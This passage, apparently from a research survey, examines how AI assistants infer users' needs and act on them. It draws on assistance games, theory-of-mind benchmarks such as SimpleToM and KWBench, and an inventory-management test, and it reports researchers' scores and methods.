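Giving help can also change the evidence, sometimes for the worse. Before building Lumière, Horvitz and colleagues gave people spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would occasionally offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who watched people's screens and typed it. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. When they guessed wrong, people tended to take the advice seriously and experiment with the features it mentioned. The experts mistook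 this behavior, which their own advice had caused, for confirmation and continued to push people in the wrong direction. With practice, they offered advice less readily and phrased it conditionally, as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

### People who adapt to the assistant

The people in that study reacted to advice without meaning to mislead anyone, but people can also choose what to reveal based on how they expect the assistant to respond. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The paper proves that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current situation and the robot's belief about what the person wants. The belief therefore remains a sufficient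 summary of the past even when the person adapts.

How the person informs that belief, however, depends on what the robot can do with it. In one of their examples, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that had considered every value of θ equally likely would then learn only that θ is above 0.5, put its average at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that expects her to act as if alone infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

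If the robot had to make 90 of a single kind, this signal would be useless and she should go back to making two paperclips. Neither her preference nor the robot's skill at inference would have changed, but the robot would see different evidence because its options were different.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games of this kind and found similar behaviour. In their solutions the human teaches, and the robot does better for the human by interpreting the behaviour as teaching. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best strategy depends partly on what the robot currently believes, which both players can work out. A shop owner who expects an assistant to rewrite anything she mentions may likewise keep quiet about the voucher code, and the assistant will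 then know less about her needs because of how it acts.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) compared two ways to build a system that learns what a person wants and acts on it. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single planner does both. For example, a robot might have to bake a pie for Alice, who is at work and can't tell it whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The single planner can make the crust, which is the same for all three, then wait for her to come home, ask her and add the filling. Separate modules can't form this plan because the module that bakes can't ask questions. The module that asks has no information about what the robot will be doing, so it may waste Alice's time with irrelevant questions, such as what colour she would paint her house. The two designs are equivalent when all communication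 happens before any action.

The pie-baking robot still bases its choices on a belief. Its advantage is that it can plan to improve that belief later, when doing so will be easy and useful.

### Training belief and action with separate signals

Shah's comparison concerns ideal planners. A system that has to learn from experience faces a further difficulty, because a bad outcome doesn't show whether the belief or the action was at fault. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, ran into this problem in a block-building game based on Minecraft. A simulated human builder can see the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer it, from more than 10^400 possible plans, by watching what the builder does. Each correct change to the blocks earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

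Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour directly from rewards. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, the assistant it trained contributed 0.0% of the house. They think the clearest signal early in training was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. It had never learned to tell what the builder wanted, although its inaction can look like an unwillingness to act. Even after the researchers dropped its memory component, adjusted the rewards and added a training signal for correct blocks, it built only 7.2%.

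The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network with separate outputs for predicting the plan, predicting the builder's next action, choosing the assistant's action and estimating how well things will go. Each output has its own training signal, and a search procedure uses the predictions to plan ahead. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158. In a human study, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

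This is good evidence that a system can learn to help much better when its beliefs have their own training signal. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because AssistanceZero also learned from planning ahead with search and PPO didn't. The assistant performed just as well with search switched off after training, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its advantage, but search during training might.

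Laidlaw and colleagues did not completely separate noticing from acting either. The outputs share a network, and the part that predicts the plan learns from games the assistant has played. Training the assistant to act differently changes those games, which also affects what it learns to notice.

### Needs that look alike

In the hundred conversations, noticing is a single judgement, but a long conversation gives an assistant many chances to correct its first impression. Suppose a detector has to distinguish ten equally common needs. It always recognises eight of them, but the other two look identical to it, so it has to guess between them and is right 90% of the time overall. A second detector identifies each need correctly only half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. The first detector is far better after one message. After fifty independent pieces of evidence,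 though, the second will almost certainly have found the right need, because the correct answer keeps coming up more often than any other. The first will still be right only 90% of the time, because more evidence doesn't help it tell the last two needs apart.

Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proved a general version of this. They study robots controlled by brain signals, where a decoder repeatedly guesses the user's goal and the robot heads for whichever goal currently seems most likely. They measure regret, the extra cost compared with a robot that knows the goal from the start. Let *K* be the number of goals, and let Γ measure how fast the evidence separates the two goals that are hardest to tell apart. After *t* observations, the probability of choosing the wrong goal is at most (*K* − 1)e^(−*t*Γ). Adding this up over any number of steps gives a limit on the expected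 number of wrong choices:

expected wrong choices ≤ (*K* − 1) / (e^Γ − 1)

If every pair of goals is distinguishable, Γ is above zero and regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. If any two goals look identical, Γ is zero and regret grows in proportion to time, regardless of the decoder's average accuracy.

Kim and colleagues simulated five decoders for four goals, all exactly 50% accurate. Regret over 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6, depending on which goals each decoder confused. Their example from real brain recordings is less convincing. Two decoders each got 20 of 57 validation trials right, and one produced 9.6 times as much regret as the other. But on the held-out data used to measure regret, the decoders were 48% and 35% accurate, so ordinary accuracy may explain part of the gap. When all the decoders being compared used the same type of signal, accuracy and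 Γ tended to rise together, and Γ added little. It isn't clear which of these cases a set of chat assistants would resemble.

The result depends on every wrong choice making the outcome worse. If two needs call for the same reply, an assistant can confuse them without harming anyone. The result also depends on the assistant's actions not changing the evidence it gets. One shop owner might want to hear about the voucher bug, while another might have a colleague who is already fixing it. If they wrote identical messages, the assistant couldn't tell them apart by reading carefully, but it could by asking a question.

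### When two scores are enough

The split between belief and action is exact when the assistant's actions can't change the evidence it receives, its belief covers everything that affects the losses, and the tester knows those losses and which actions are available. The tester can then find the lowest loss anyone could achieve with that belief and attribute any further loss to acting, as in the hundred conversations. A test that gives every assistant the same transcript and scores a single reply nearly meets these conditions. The paperclip game also meets the condition about evidence once the robot starts production, because the robot then learns nothing more about the person's preferences.

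In real assistants, belief and action can usually be separated only approximately, because the assistants can't compute the ideal belief. *More Than Irrational* (2025) considers an assistant that helps people with limited or biased memories by reminding them of things they have seen. The assistant has to track what each person may currently remember, and the number of possibilities can grow during the interaction. Standard planning methods work poorly with beliefs of that size, so a practical system has to simplify them. Whether a simplified belief is good enough depends on the decision. "She wants the checkout to work" may be enough for an assistant deciding how to fix the crash, but not for one deciding whether to mention vouchers. Testers can still score belief and action separately if they check the beliefs that matter for the actions they are testing.

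Separate scores for noticing and acting become misleading when the assistant's behaviour strongly affects what people reveal or want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning their own preferences, as someone might try several slot machines to find out which pays best. Methods that assume people already know what they want can fail here because an early choice may be an experiment. An assistant that mistook it for a settled preference and started choosing for them could also stop them from finding out what they prefer.

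*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures the joint success of a human and an assistant over many rounds, with a sequence of preferences fixed before play begins. It also proves that there are fundamental limits to learning the best assistance in an adaptive setting, where preferences need not be fixed in advance. If an assistant's suggestions change what a person wants, a tester can't write down the need in advance and then check whether the assistant found it.

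In a long conversation, a tester can partly separate belief from action by stopping at a chosen message and giving several assistants the same transcript up to that point. They all have the same evidence, so differences in their next replies come from how each assistant interprets it and what it does in response. But the test doesn't measure whether an assistant would have asked a better question earlier.

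## Asking the assistant directly what the person needs

Even when several assistants have read the same transcript, a tester has to find out what each has inferred from it. The simplest way is to ask two kinds of question about one scene. A naming question is about what someone in the scene knows, wants or feels. A using question doesn't mention that fact, but its answer depends on it. If a model gets the naming question right and the using question wrong, it seems to have had the information and failed to use it.

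Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Most tests of it in language models use short stories about invented characters, so they measure how well a model understands a third party and give only indirect evidence of how it would treat a user.

### Naming a belief and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, assembled 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody is unaware of something important. In one, a can of Pringles has gone mouldy inside, and Mary takes it to the supermarket till. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

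- **Mental state:** is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** she paid for them, so was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales and locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers all accepted.

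The paper now covers 21 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 that were added after its first version. A model that guessed would score about 50% on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
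| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview have the same mental-state score, but o1-preview scores almost 35 points higher on predicting behaviour. So on this test, two models can be equally good at identifying what a character knows but differ widely in how well they use that information. The last three models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to help, although GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both questions that test this use.

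Many of the judgement scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so these models were consistently answering as if Mary knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, though the neighbour has no way of knowing about the snake. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the judgement question, and the three models they checked never scored above 30%. People who answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories were much more consistent across the three types of question.

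An assistant that made this mistake about a user could neglect a need it had noticed. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read about a banned growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Its user, a professional athlete, eats there regularly. If the assistant assumes he has read the same reports, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him. Similarly, an assistant that found the voucher bug might assume the shop owner already knew about it.

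### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, give the difference between the two kinds of score a name and a formula:

explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy at naming mental states − accuracy at questions that require using them

They tested three open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B named mental states with 99.4% accuracy, but when it had to use them, it got only 28.9% of behaviour questions and 26.2% of judgement questions right. The gap between the first score and the average of the other two is 71.9 points. Its overall accuracy of 51.5% looks like guessing and hides how far apart those scores are.

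Such a gap could mean that the model lacks some ability it needs to get from a belief to its consequences, or that it has the ability but doesn't use it under ordinary conditions. A developer would have to train a missing ability but might bring out an unused one with a better prompt. Saxena and colleagues tested how much of the gap several kinds of help would close.

The lightest of the three methods was a reminder, which Gu and colleagues had introduced. The model answered the mental-state question first, and its answer then appeared above the behaviour or judgement question. The second method was a worked example, which was a behaviour question from the same family of situations with the correct answer filled in. In the third, the researchers used the worked example to make three small updates to a set of added weights, had the model answer the new question, and then reset the weights.

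| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Weight updates | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and weight updates | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |
| Worked example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |

The reminder only repeats an answer Llama had just produced, without adding any facts about the story. It still more than doubles the behaviour score, which is good evidence that Llama fails partly because it doesn't use an ability it has. Most of the improvement from 28.9% to 69.7% comes from the reminder, and the weight updates add 6.5 points. The judgement score stays well below chance with every kind of help, so Llama may lack the ability it needs for judgement.

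The worked example almost halved Llama's judgement score while more than doubling its behaviour score. Qwen2.5-7B's judgement score also fell, from 74.0% to 45.4%, but GPT-oss-20B's rose from 3.1% to 26.8%. The example was always a behaviour question, so a model may have learned how to answer that type of question without learning what a character's ignorance implies more generally. Llama's overall accuracy rose by eight points, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have missed the fall in its judgement score.

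Recovery shows that ordinary testing underestimates what a model can achieve with help, but a correct answer in an example or a weight update can also teach the model something new. Saxena and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the model had the ability all along. They tested the role of correct answers on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs such as what Anne thinks Bob thinks. Updating Llama's weights on the correct answers to related questions raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4%, while updating them on the text of the stories alone made no difference. The gain therefore depended on the answers, but they could have either taught the model something new or prompted an ability it already had. The remaining errors do not prove that an ability is missing, since some other kind of help might have worked.

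Gu and colleagues' evidence from larger models avoids part of this difficulty because they supplied no correct answers. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its judgement score from 15.3% to 39.2%. Adding an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of raised it to 86.7%, and adding the reminder as well raised it to 94.7%. GPT-4o seems to have been able to make the inference once it was told what to consider.

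This evidence also has a problem, because every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact. Anything that pushes a model towards treating people as unaware will raise its scores, whether or not it reasons better. On the mental-state question, a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scores 91.8% on that question and the larger Llama-3.2-3B only 62.1%, and a tendency to answer "no" explains this more easily than better understanding in the smaller model does. Gu and colleagues chose only false beliefs because, when a character knows the truth, a model can predict her behaviour without taking her beliefs into account. That justifies including false beliefs but not leaving out true ones. If some of the crisps came in a clear bag with the mould showing, a model that always treated characters as unaware would get those stories wrong.

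### Small gaps and reversed gaps

The gap is much smaller on OpenToM, ranging from −0.8 to 8.5 points across the three models. Its naming questions ask about characters' attitudes, and its using questions ask what the characters would infer after somebody moves an object. But none of the models got more than 47% of the naming questions or 41% of the using questions right, and a small gap can result from doing badly on both as well as from doing well on both.

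On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, the gap can reverse. Qwen got 30.5% of the naming questions right and 37.8% of the using questions, a gap of −7.3 points. A typical naming question asks what a character believed in one scene, while a using question asks how the belief changed across several. The wrong options may also be easier to rule out for one kind of question than for the other. The negative gap therefore doesn't mean that Qwen used beliefs it couldn't identify. Subtracting one score from the other makes most sense on SimpleToM, where all three questions depend on the same fact.

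Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table of the correct mental states for every DynToM scene. Overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. Guessing would give about 14%. Knowing the characters' states was not enough for these models to work out how those states had changed, at least with that prompt.

The size of a gap also depends on how the tester collects the answers. Gu and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B (88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6%) give a gap of about 42 points, compared with 71.9 in Saxena and colleagues' later study. Gu and colleagues prompted the model to reply with "(A)" or "(B)", whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer. This may explain much of the difference. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that answer format also matters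 on Hi-ToM, where removing the multiple-choice options greatly improved the performance of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. It also reports that reasoning models generally did no better than others on theory-of-mind tests, so their advantage on SimpleToM may not extend to other tests.

### When nobody mentions the problem

A tester can't ask whether Mary knows about the mould without mentioning the mould and raising the question of what she knows. The shop owner's request doesn't hint that the voucher code is wrong or that she probably hasn't realised. A score of 99.4% on a direct question is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would notice the same thing unprompted.

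In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) tried to measure noticing without such hints. The benchmark has 223 workplace tasks in which the obvious reading of the request leads to the wrong analysis. The model gets the documents and the request, but no indication of what kind of problem it faces. Maloo also rewrote any line in the documents that stood out enough to make its importance obvious.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The documents show that the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful dismissal and that he alone runs three critical systems. A specialist would realise that the plan may become evidence in court and write it accordingly. Every frontier model drafted a conventional coaching plan and scored zero.

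Each task has five mandatory criteria, and a response that fails any of them gets no credit. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models and passed 27.9% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 21.1%. On the tasks it failed, Claude still met about 60% of the secondary criteria for thoroughness, so much of its work was competent but addressed the wrong problem.

These results show that frontier models often produce the wrong kind of answer when nobody points out the difficulty, but they don't show how often the models failed to notice it. Maloo writes that the models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, but did not run the same tasks with hints, so the gap between prompted and unprompted performance is unknown. The mandatory criteria also mix noticing with acting. One of them requires every goal in the plan to be something the engineer can achieve alone, so that he can't blame his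 colleagues if he fails. A model could recognise the legal risk and still overlook that precaution. The study also had no human baseline, used a single AI model to judge all the answers, and reported each model's best score from three runs.

### Predicting people and dealing with them

SimpleToM calls its behaviour question "applied", but predicting what Mary will do is different from doing something for her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use "literal theory of mind" for predicting other people's behaviour or mental states and "functional theory of mind" for adapting one's own behaviour to them. By these definitions, predicting that Mary will pay is still literal theory of mind, while warning her about the mould would be functional.

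Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win adds a point and a loss subtracts one. Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time but scored 0.97 points per round less than the best possible player, about the same as choosing at random. A player who used its predictions sensibly would have fallen only 0.05 points per round short. Nearly the whole loss therefore came from acting, by the same calculation as for the hundred conversations.

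These models did not reliably choose the right move even when the prompt told them what the opponent would do. Llama-3-70B, given the opponent's actual next move, still lost 0.24 points per round, while a simple program that learned the game from scratch lost 0.08.

The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern. It lost only 0.07 points per round but predicted the opponent's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. Had it acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.54 points per round, so the calculation would give it a negative loss from acting, which makes no sense. The prediction questions did not reveal what guided its play. Asking a model directly can therefore underestimate what it has noticed as well as overestimate it.

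The form of the question mattered here too. Another model, Mixtral, predicted 96.7% of moves when the researchers read its next-word probabilities, but only 59.6% when it had to answer a question. The models are also old, the games are very simple, and nobody in the games needed help.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on a task closer to a user's request. They showed a table of coloured blocks to nine models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A partition hid one block from a person on the far side of the table. If that block was the largest and the person asked the model to move "the largest block", they must have meant the largest one they could see.

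The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the person could see. When asked to carry out the instruction without first writing out any reasoning, they chose the right block only 12.0% of the time and usually picked the one hidden from the person. Seven of the nine models failed in all 12 scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in all 12. Zhang and colleagues retested seven models in scenes where the right block was also the obvious choice from the model's own side. Each got at least 11 of 12 right, so these models could see the blocks and follow instructions.

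Putting the question about visibility immediately before the instruction raised the overall success rate to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from 0 to 10 scenes out of 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Several models also improved when they reasoned before answering. Some current systems therefore seem to have the ability but not use it until they are asked the question, while for others the question is not enough. Twelve scenes are too few to rank the models reliably. Adults in published studies of similar tasks make the same mistake, with a gap of about 44 points compared with 59 for these models, so a large gap alone does not mean that a model lacks an ordinary human ability.

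### What a tester should report

Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting how accurately a model names mental states separately from how accurately it uses them. They would split the second score by type of question, because help with predicting behaviour can harm judgement, and would score questions about change over time separately. To find out what kind of help works, they would give a model the same answered questions once as examples and once as training data. They would also compare any combination of methods with each method alone.

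Testers should also report the score that guessing would give, how people do on the same items, and whether the model chose among options or wrote its own answer. They also need to count the items on which the model named the relevant facts and used them, did only one, or did neither, because separate averages for naming and using can't show whether the model failed to use the particular facts it had named.

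Testers should also report how much they prompted the assistant. For the shop owner's request, a tester could prepare 100 files, 50 of them with a voucher bug, and use each file in three fresh conversations. The tester would ask the assistant only to fix the crash in the first conversation, to fix it and consider what else the owner might want to know in the second, and to say whether the voucher code is correct in the third. The 50 files without the bug would show whether the assistant reports a bug every time. Scoring the free-form replies is also difficult.

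Suppose the assistant mentions the voucher bug in 30 of the 50 faulty files when asked only for the fix, and finds it in those 30 and 18 more when asked directly. The tester can report that the assistant identified the bug in 18 files only when asked directly, but not whether it had already noticed the bug in those files without mentioning it.

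## Supplying the missing information to find where help breaks down

The tester can now take the 18 files in which the assistant found the voucher bug only when asked, and add a description of the bug to the prompt while keeping the owner's request the same. If the assistant then tells the owner about the bug, it was probably missing the information before. If it still says nothing, or rewrites the voucher code unasked, the problem is in how it acts.

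A large improvement therefore suggests that the model failed to notice the need, and a small one suggests that it failed to act well on it, but neither result is conclusive. Saxena and colleagues more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour just by repeating the model's own answer back to it, so a large improvement can also mean that a model had the information but wasn't using it.

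### What to supply

The added text has to state a fact and leave the decision to the assistant. A line such as "tell the owner about the vouchers" would only test whether the assistant follows instructions. *When History Lies* (2026) describes one way to avoid giving away the answer. It tests assistants that call software functions in conversations with misleading histories, and for comparison it gives them a summary of the true situation. The summary must copy names, dates and amounts exactly and may not use phrases like "should call". The researchers discard any summary that names the right function, omits something the decision depends on or adds unsupported evidence.

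Even a bare fact is a hint, because the assistant may infer that someone included it for a reason. As a control, the tester could add an equally prominent fact that doesn't matter to the owner, such as the age of the file's date format. An assistant that reports both facts is probably repeating whatever is prominent in the prompt.

A small improvement may have causes other than how well the assistant acts. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's decisions from their past behaviour, uses the same method and notes that the decisive information may still be missing, the correct answer may be ambiguous, or the case may be hard. For example, if the owner's wishes depend on whether a colleague is already fixing the vouchers, an assistant told only about the bug still has to guess.

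### Spelling out who knows what

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, applied the method to a text game in which every scene has a clear right action. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. The model reads a scene in which players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers, then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask or tell another player something, which loses half a point, or pass with no penalty.

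If the teammate left before somebody swapped the contents, the model should tell them about the swap. If the teammate is already right about the contents, telling them wastes half a point. Models that had to act without first reasoning in writing often made this mistake. In one scene, the teammate saw an orange go into a bag and left, and nobody moved it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still told the teammate about the orange, a small case of overreach.

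Ackerman then replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rules and scoring unchanged. The table shows how the models that had at least partly succeeded at the original game scored on average when they answered without written reasoning. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

| What the model has to work out | With the story | With the list |
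|---|---|---|
| Whether it lacks information itself | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether its teammate's knowledge is out of date | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

Once these models had the list, they usually chose well, so most of their trouble came before they chose an action. The list was shorter than the story, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate experiment, adding irrelevant events to the stories had small and inconsistent effects, while adding more changes in what people knew lowered the accuracy of models that could do the task.

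Six of the seven weakest models that were still available, however, showed no consistent improvement, and the average for all seven on judging true and false beliefs rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. They answered a basic comprehension question about the scenes almost perfectly, so they seem to have failed to use the list to make a decision. These models may also have had trouble noticing, but supplying information can't reveal that if the model can't act on it.

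The list helped the better models even though their answers to direct questions suggested good noticing. Six of them were right 95.0% of the time when asked whether the teammate knew for certain what was in the container, and 99.7% of the time when asked what a mistaken teammate believed was in it. One reason for this mismatch may be that the 99.7% comes only from scenes in which the teammate was wrong, whereas needless telling happens when the teammate is right. Ackerman's explanation is that the models track beliefs too weakly to support a decision made in a single step. If so, the list helped them in much the same way as the reminder helped Llama.

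The two methods give the most similar results on whether models recognise their own ignorance. When a model had left the room and others had stayed, it should have realised that the contents might have changed and asked its teammate. The models did badly at this, and also when asked directly whether they knew the contents for certain, which they answered correctly 61.5% of the time. The list raised their score for acting to 91.9%, though it gave them a good deal of help by including the fact that things can happen while a player is outside.

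### What the user hasn't mentioned

An assistant that doesn't realise it lacks information has no reason to ask for it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied this problem in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They built 5,181 scenarios from 584 real images. Each scenario includes a user's question and a hidden profile of that user. In one, the user feels like fixing a buzzing electrical outlet and asks how to take the cover off. According to her profile, she is 78, has shaky hands and mental fog, and lives far from emergency help.

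A language model wrote the profiles and questions, and was instructed not to reveal the user's circumstances in the question. The assistant can therefore learn about the woman's hands only by noticing that the safe answer depends on something it doesn't know, and then asking. The eight models Sun and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases.

GPT-5 also judged the answers, scoring them from 1 to 5 on risk recognition, empathy, personalisation, reasoning about safety and offering a way out of danger. Without the profile, no model averaged more than 2.6 in any of the 12 subject areas. All eight models scored higher when the prompt included the profile. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can use such information but rarely recognise that they need it.

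The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the improvement is not a good measure of how much noticing matters. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to identify "what the user truly needs", which the other prompt lacked. The scoring rules limited an answer to 1 for personalisation if it mentioned no details about the user, and limited general safety advice to 2 for reasoning. An answer subject to both limits could average at most 3.6, even with full marks on everything else. The rules also required strict scoring to highlight differences between answers with and without the profile. On a sample, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

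A fairer comparison would use the same instructions in both prompts. It could also include a version that says only that the assistant may not know everything relevant about the user. If that sentence led models to ask about the woman's health, it would suggest that they can recognise missing information but don't usually look for it.

Some evidence suggests that a request alone can show when more information is needed. Sun and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to identify questions that an assistant shouldn't answer without knowing more. Given one such question and one that was safe to answer, it ranked them correctly 97.8% of the time, compared with roughly 76% to 82% for general models that were only prompted to judge the risk. However, the training and test questions came from similar generation processes, so the classifier may have learned some quirks of how they were generated.

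### Twenty-six weeks of hidden trouble

Supplying the truth can make an assistant look worse than it is, because the truth may include things the assistant had no way to know. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) avoids this by comparing each model with a calculated policy given the same evidence. In the test, the model manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and must try to keep total cost down.

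Each week the model reads a dashboard and decides how much to order, from which supplier and by which route. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, with a limit of 20 units. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. A model that spots trouble early can therefore deal with it cheaply.

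Six hidden conditions affect these costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves between normal and troubled states with fixed probabilities. The dashboard shows only symptoms of these conditions, and some are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and the count of ships using the canal falls by the same amount in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

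The model's actions don't change the hidden conditions, so every model faces the same problems in a given scenario. This nearly meets the requirement that an assistant's actions shouldn't affect the evidence it sees. The main exception is that the model can pay for a report on the canal or the supplier.

The reference policy applies Bayes' rule to the dashboard to keep a probability for every hidden state. Each week it simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each and takes the one with the lowest average cost. At the other extreme is a simple rule that orders enough each week to bring stock up to a fixed target and ignores all the symptoms. The skill score places a model between the two:

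skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

In one scenario the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, so its skill was 0.26. A negative skill means the model would have done better to ignore the symptoms. The same formula works for the hundred conversations, where ignoring the detector loses 90 points, the best use of it loses 27 and the timid assistant's policy loses 58. The timid assistant saves 32 of a possible 63 points, so its skill is 0.51.

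To measure noticing, Deb and Krishnan have the model explain each week's decision in writing. A second language model reads only the explanation and lists which of the six conditions it describes as a current problem. Detection lag is the number of weeks from the start of a problem to its first mention, averaged over the problems the model detected. To calculate the knowing-doing rate, they take the weeks in which the model correctly named a current problem and find the share in which stock still ran short.

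Four models each played 50 scenarios once, facing 283 troubles in all.

| Model | Troubles detected | Detection lag (weeks) | Knowing-doing rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | −0.23 |

The models were almost equally good at naming troubles but differed widely in how well they kept costs down. Grok and DeepSeek named troubles slightly sooner than the others, yet on average they did worse than a rule that didn't use the symptoms. DeepSeek's short lag may be partly due to the troubles it missed, which don't count towards the average lag, but that can't explain the gap in skill.

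### Too little and too much

Some of the losses came from doing too little. In one scenario, Claude recognised severe port congestion in week 16 and immediately skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it again ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck in the congestion it had described. The company had no stock for four weeks in a row, costing $660 to $823 a week, while the reference kept placing modest orders that arrived as the port cleared.

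DeepSeek did too much in another scenario. It recognised that the canal had closed, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units. It already had 117 units in transit, and demand was about 20 a week. The canal reopened after two weeks, but the company still had to pay for everything DeepSeek had bought. Its skill in that scenario was −1.45.

In the terms used for assistants, Claude neglected a problem it had noticed, and DeepSeek overreached in response to a real one. A model can be prone to both. In all nine scenarios where Claude did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight alone than the amount by which it fell behind, and it placed about nine in ten of those air orders during a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended towards inaction, mentioning spikes in freight rates but never fixing its rate in 87% of the scenarios that had them.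 The evidence that Grok and DeepSeek overreacted is weaker because it comes from reading individual runs, not from a breakdown of their costs.

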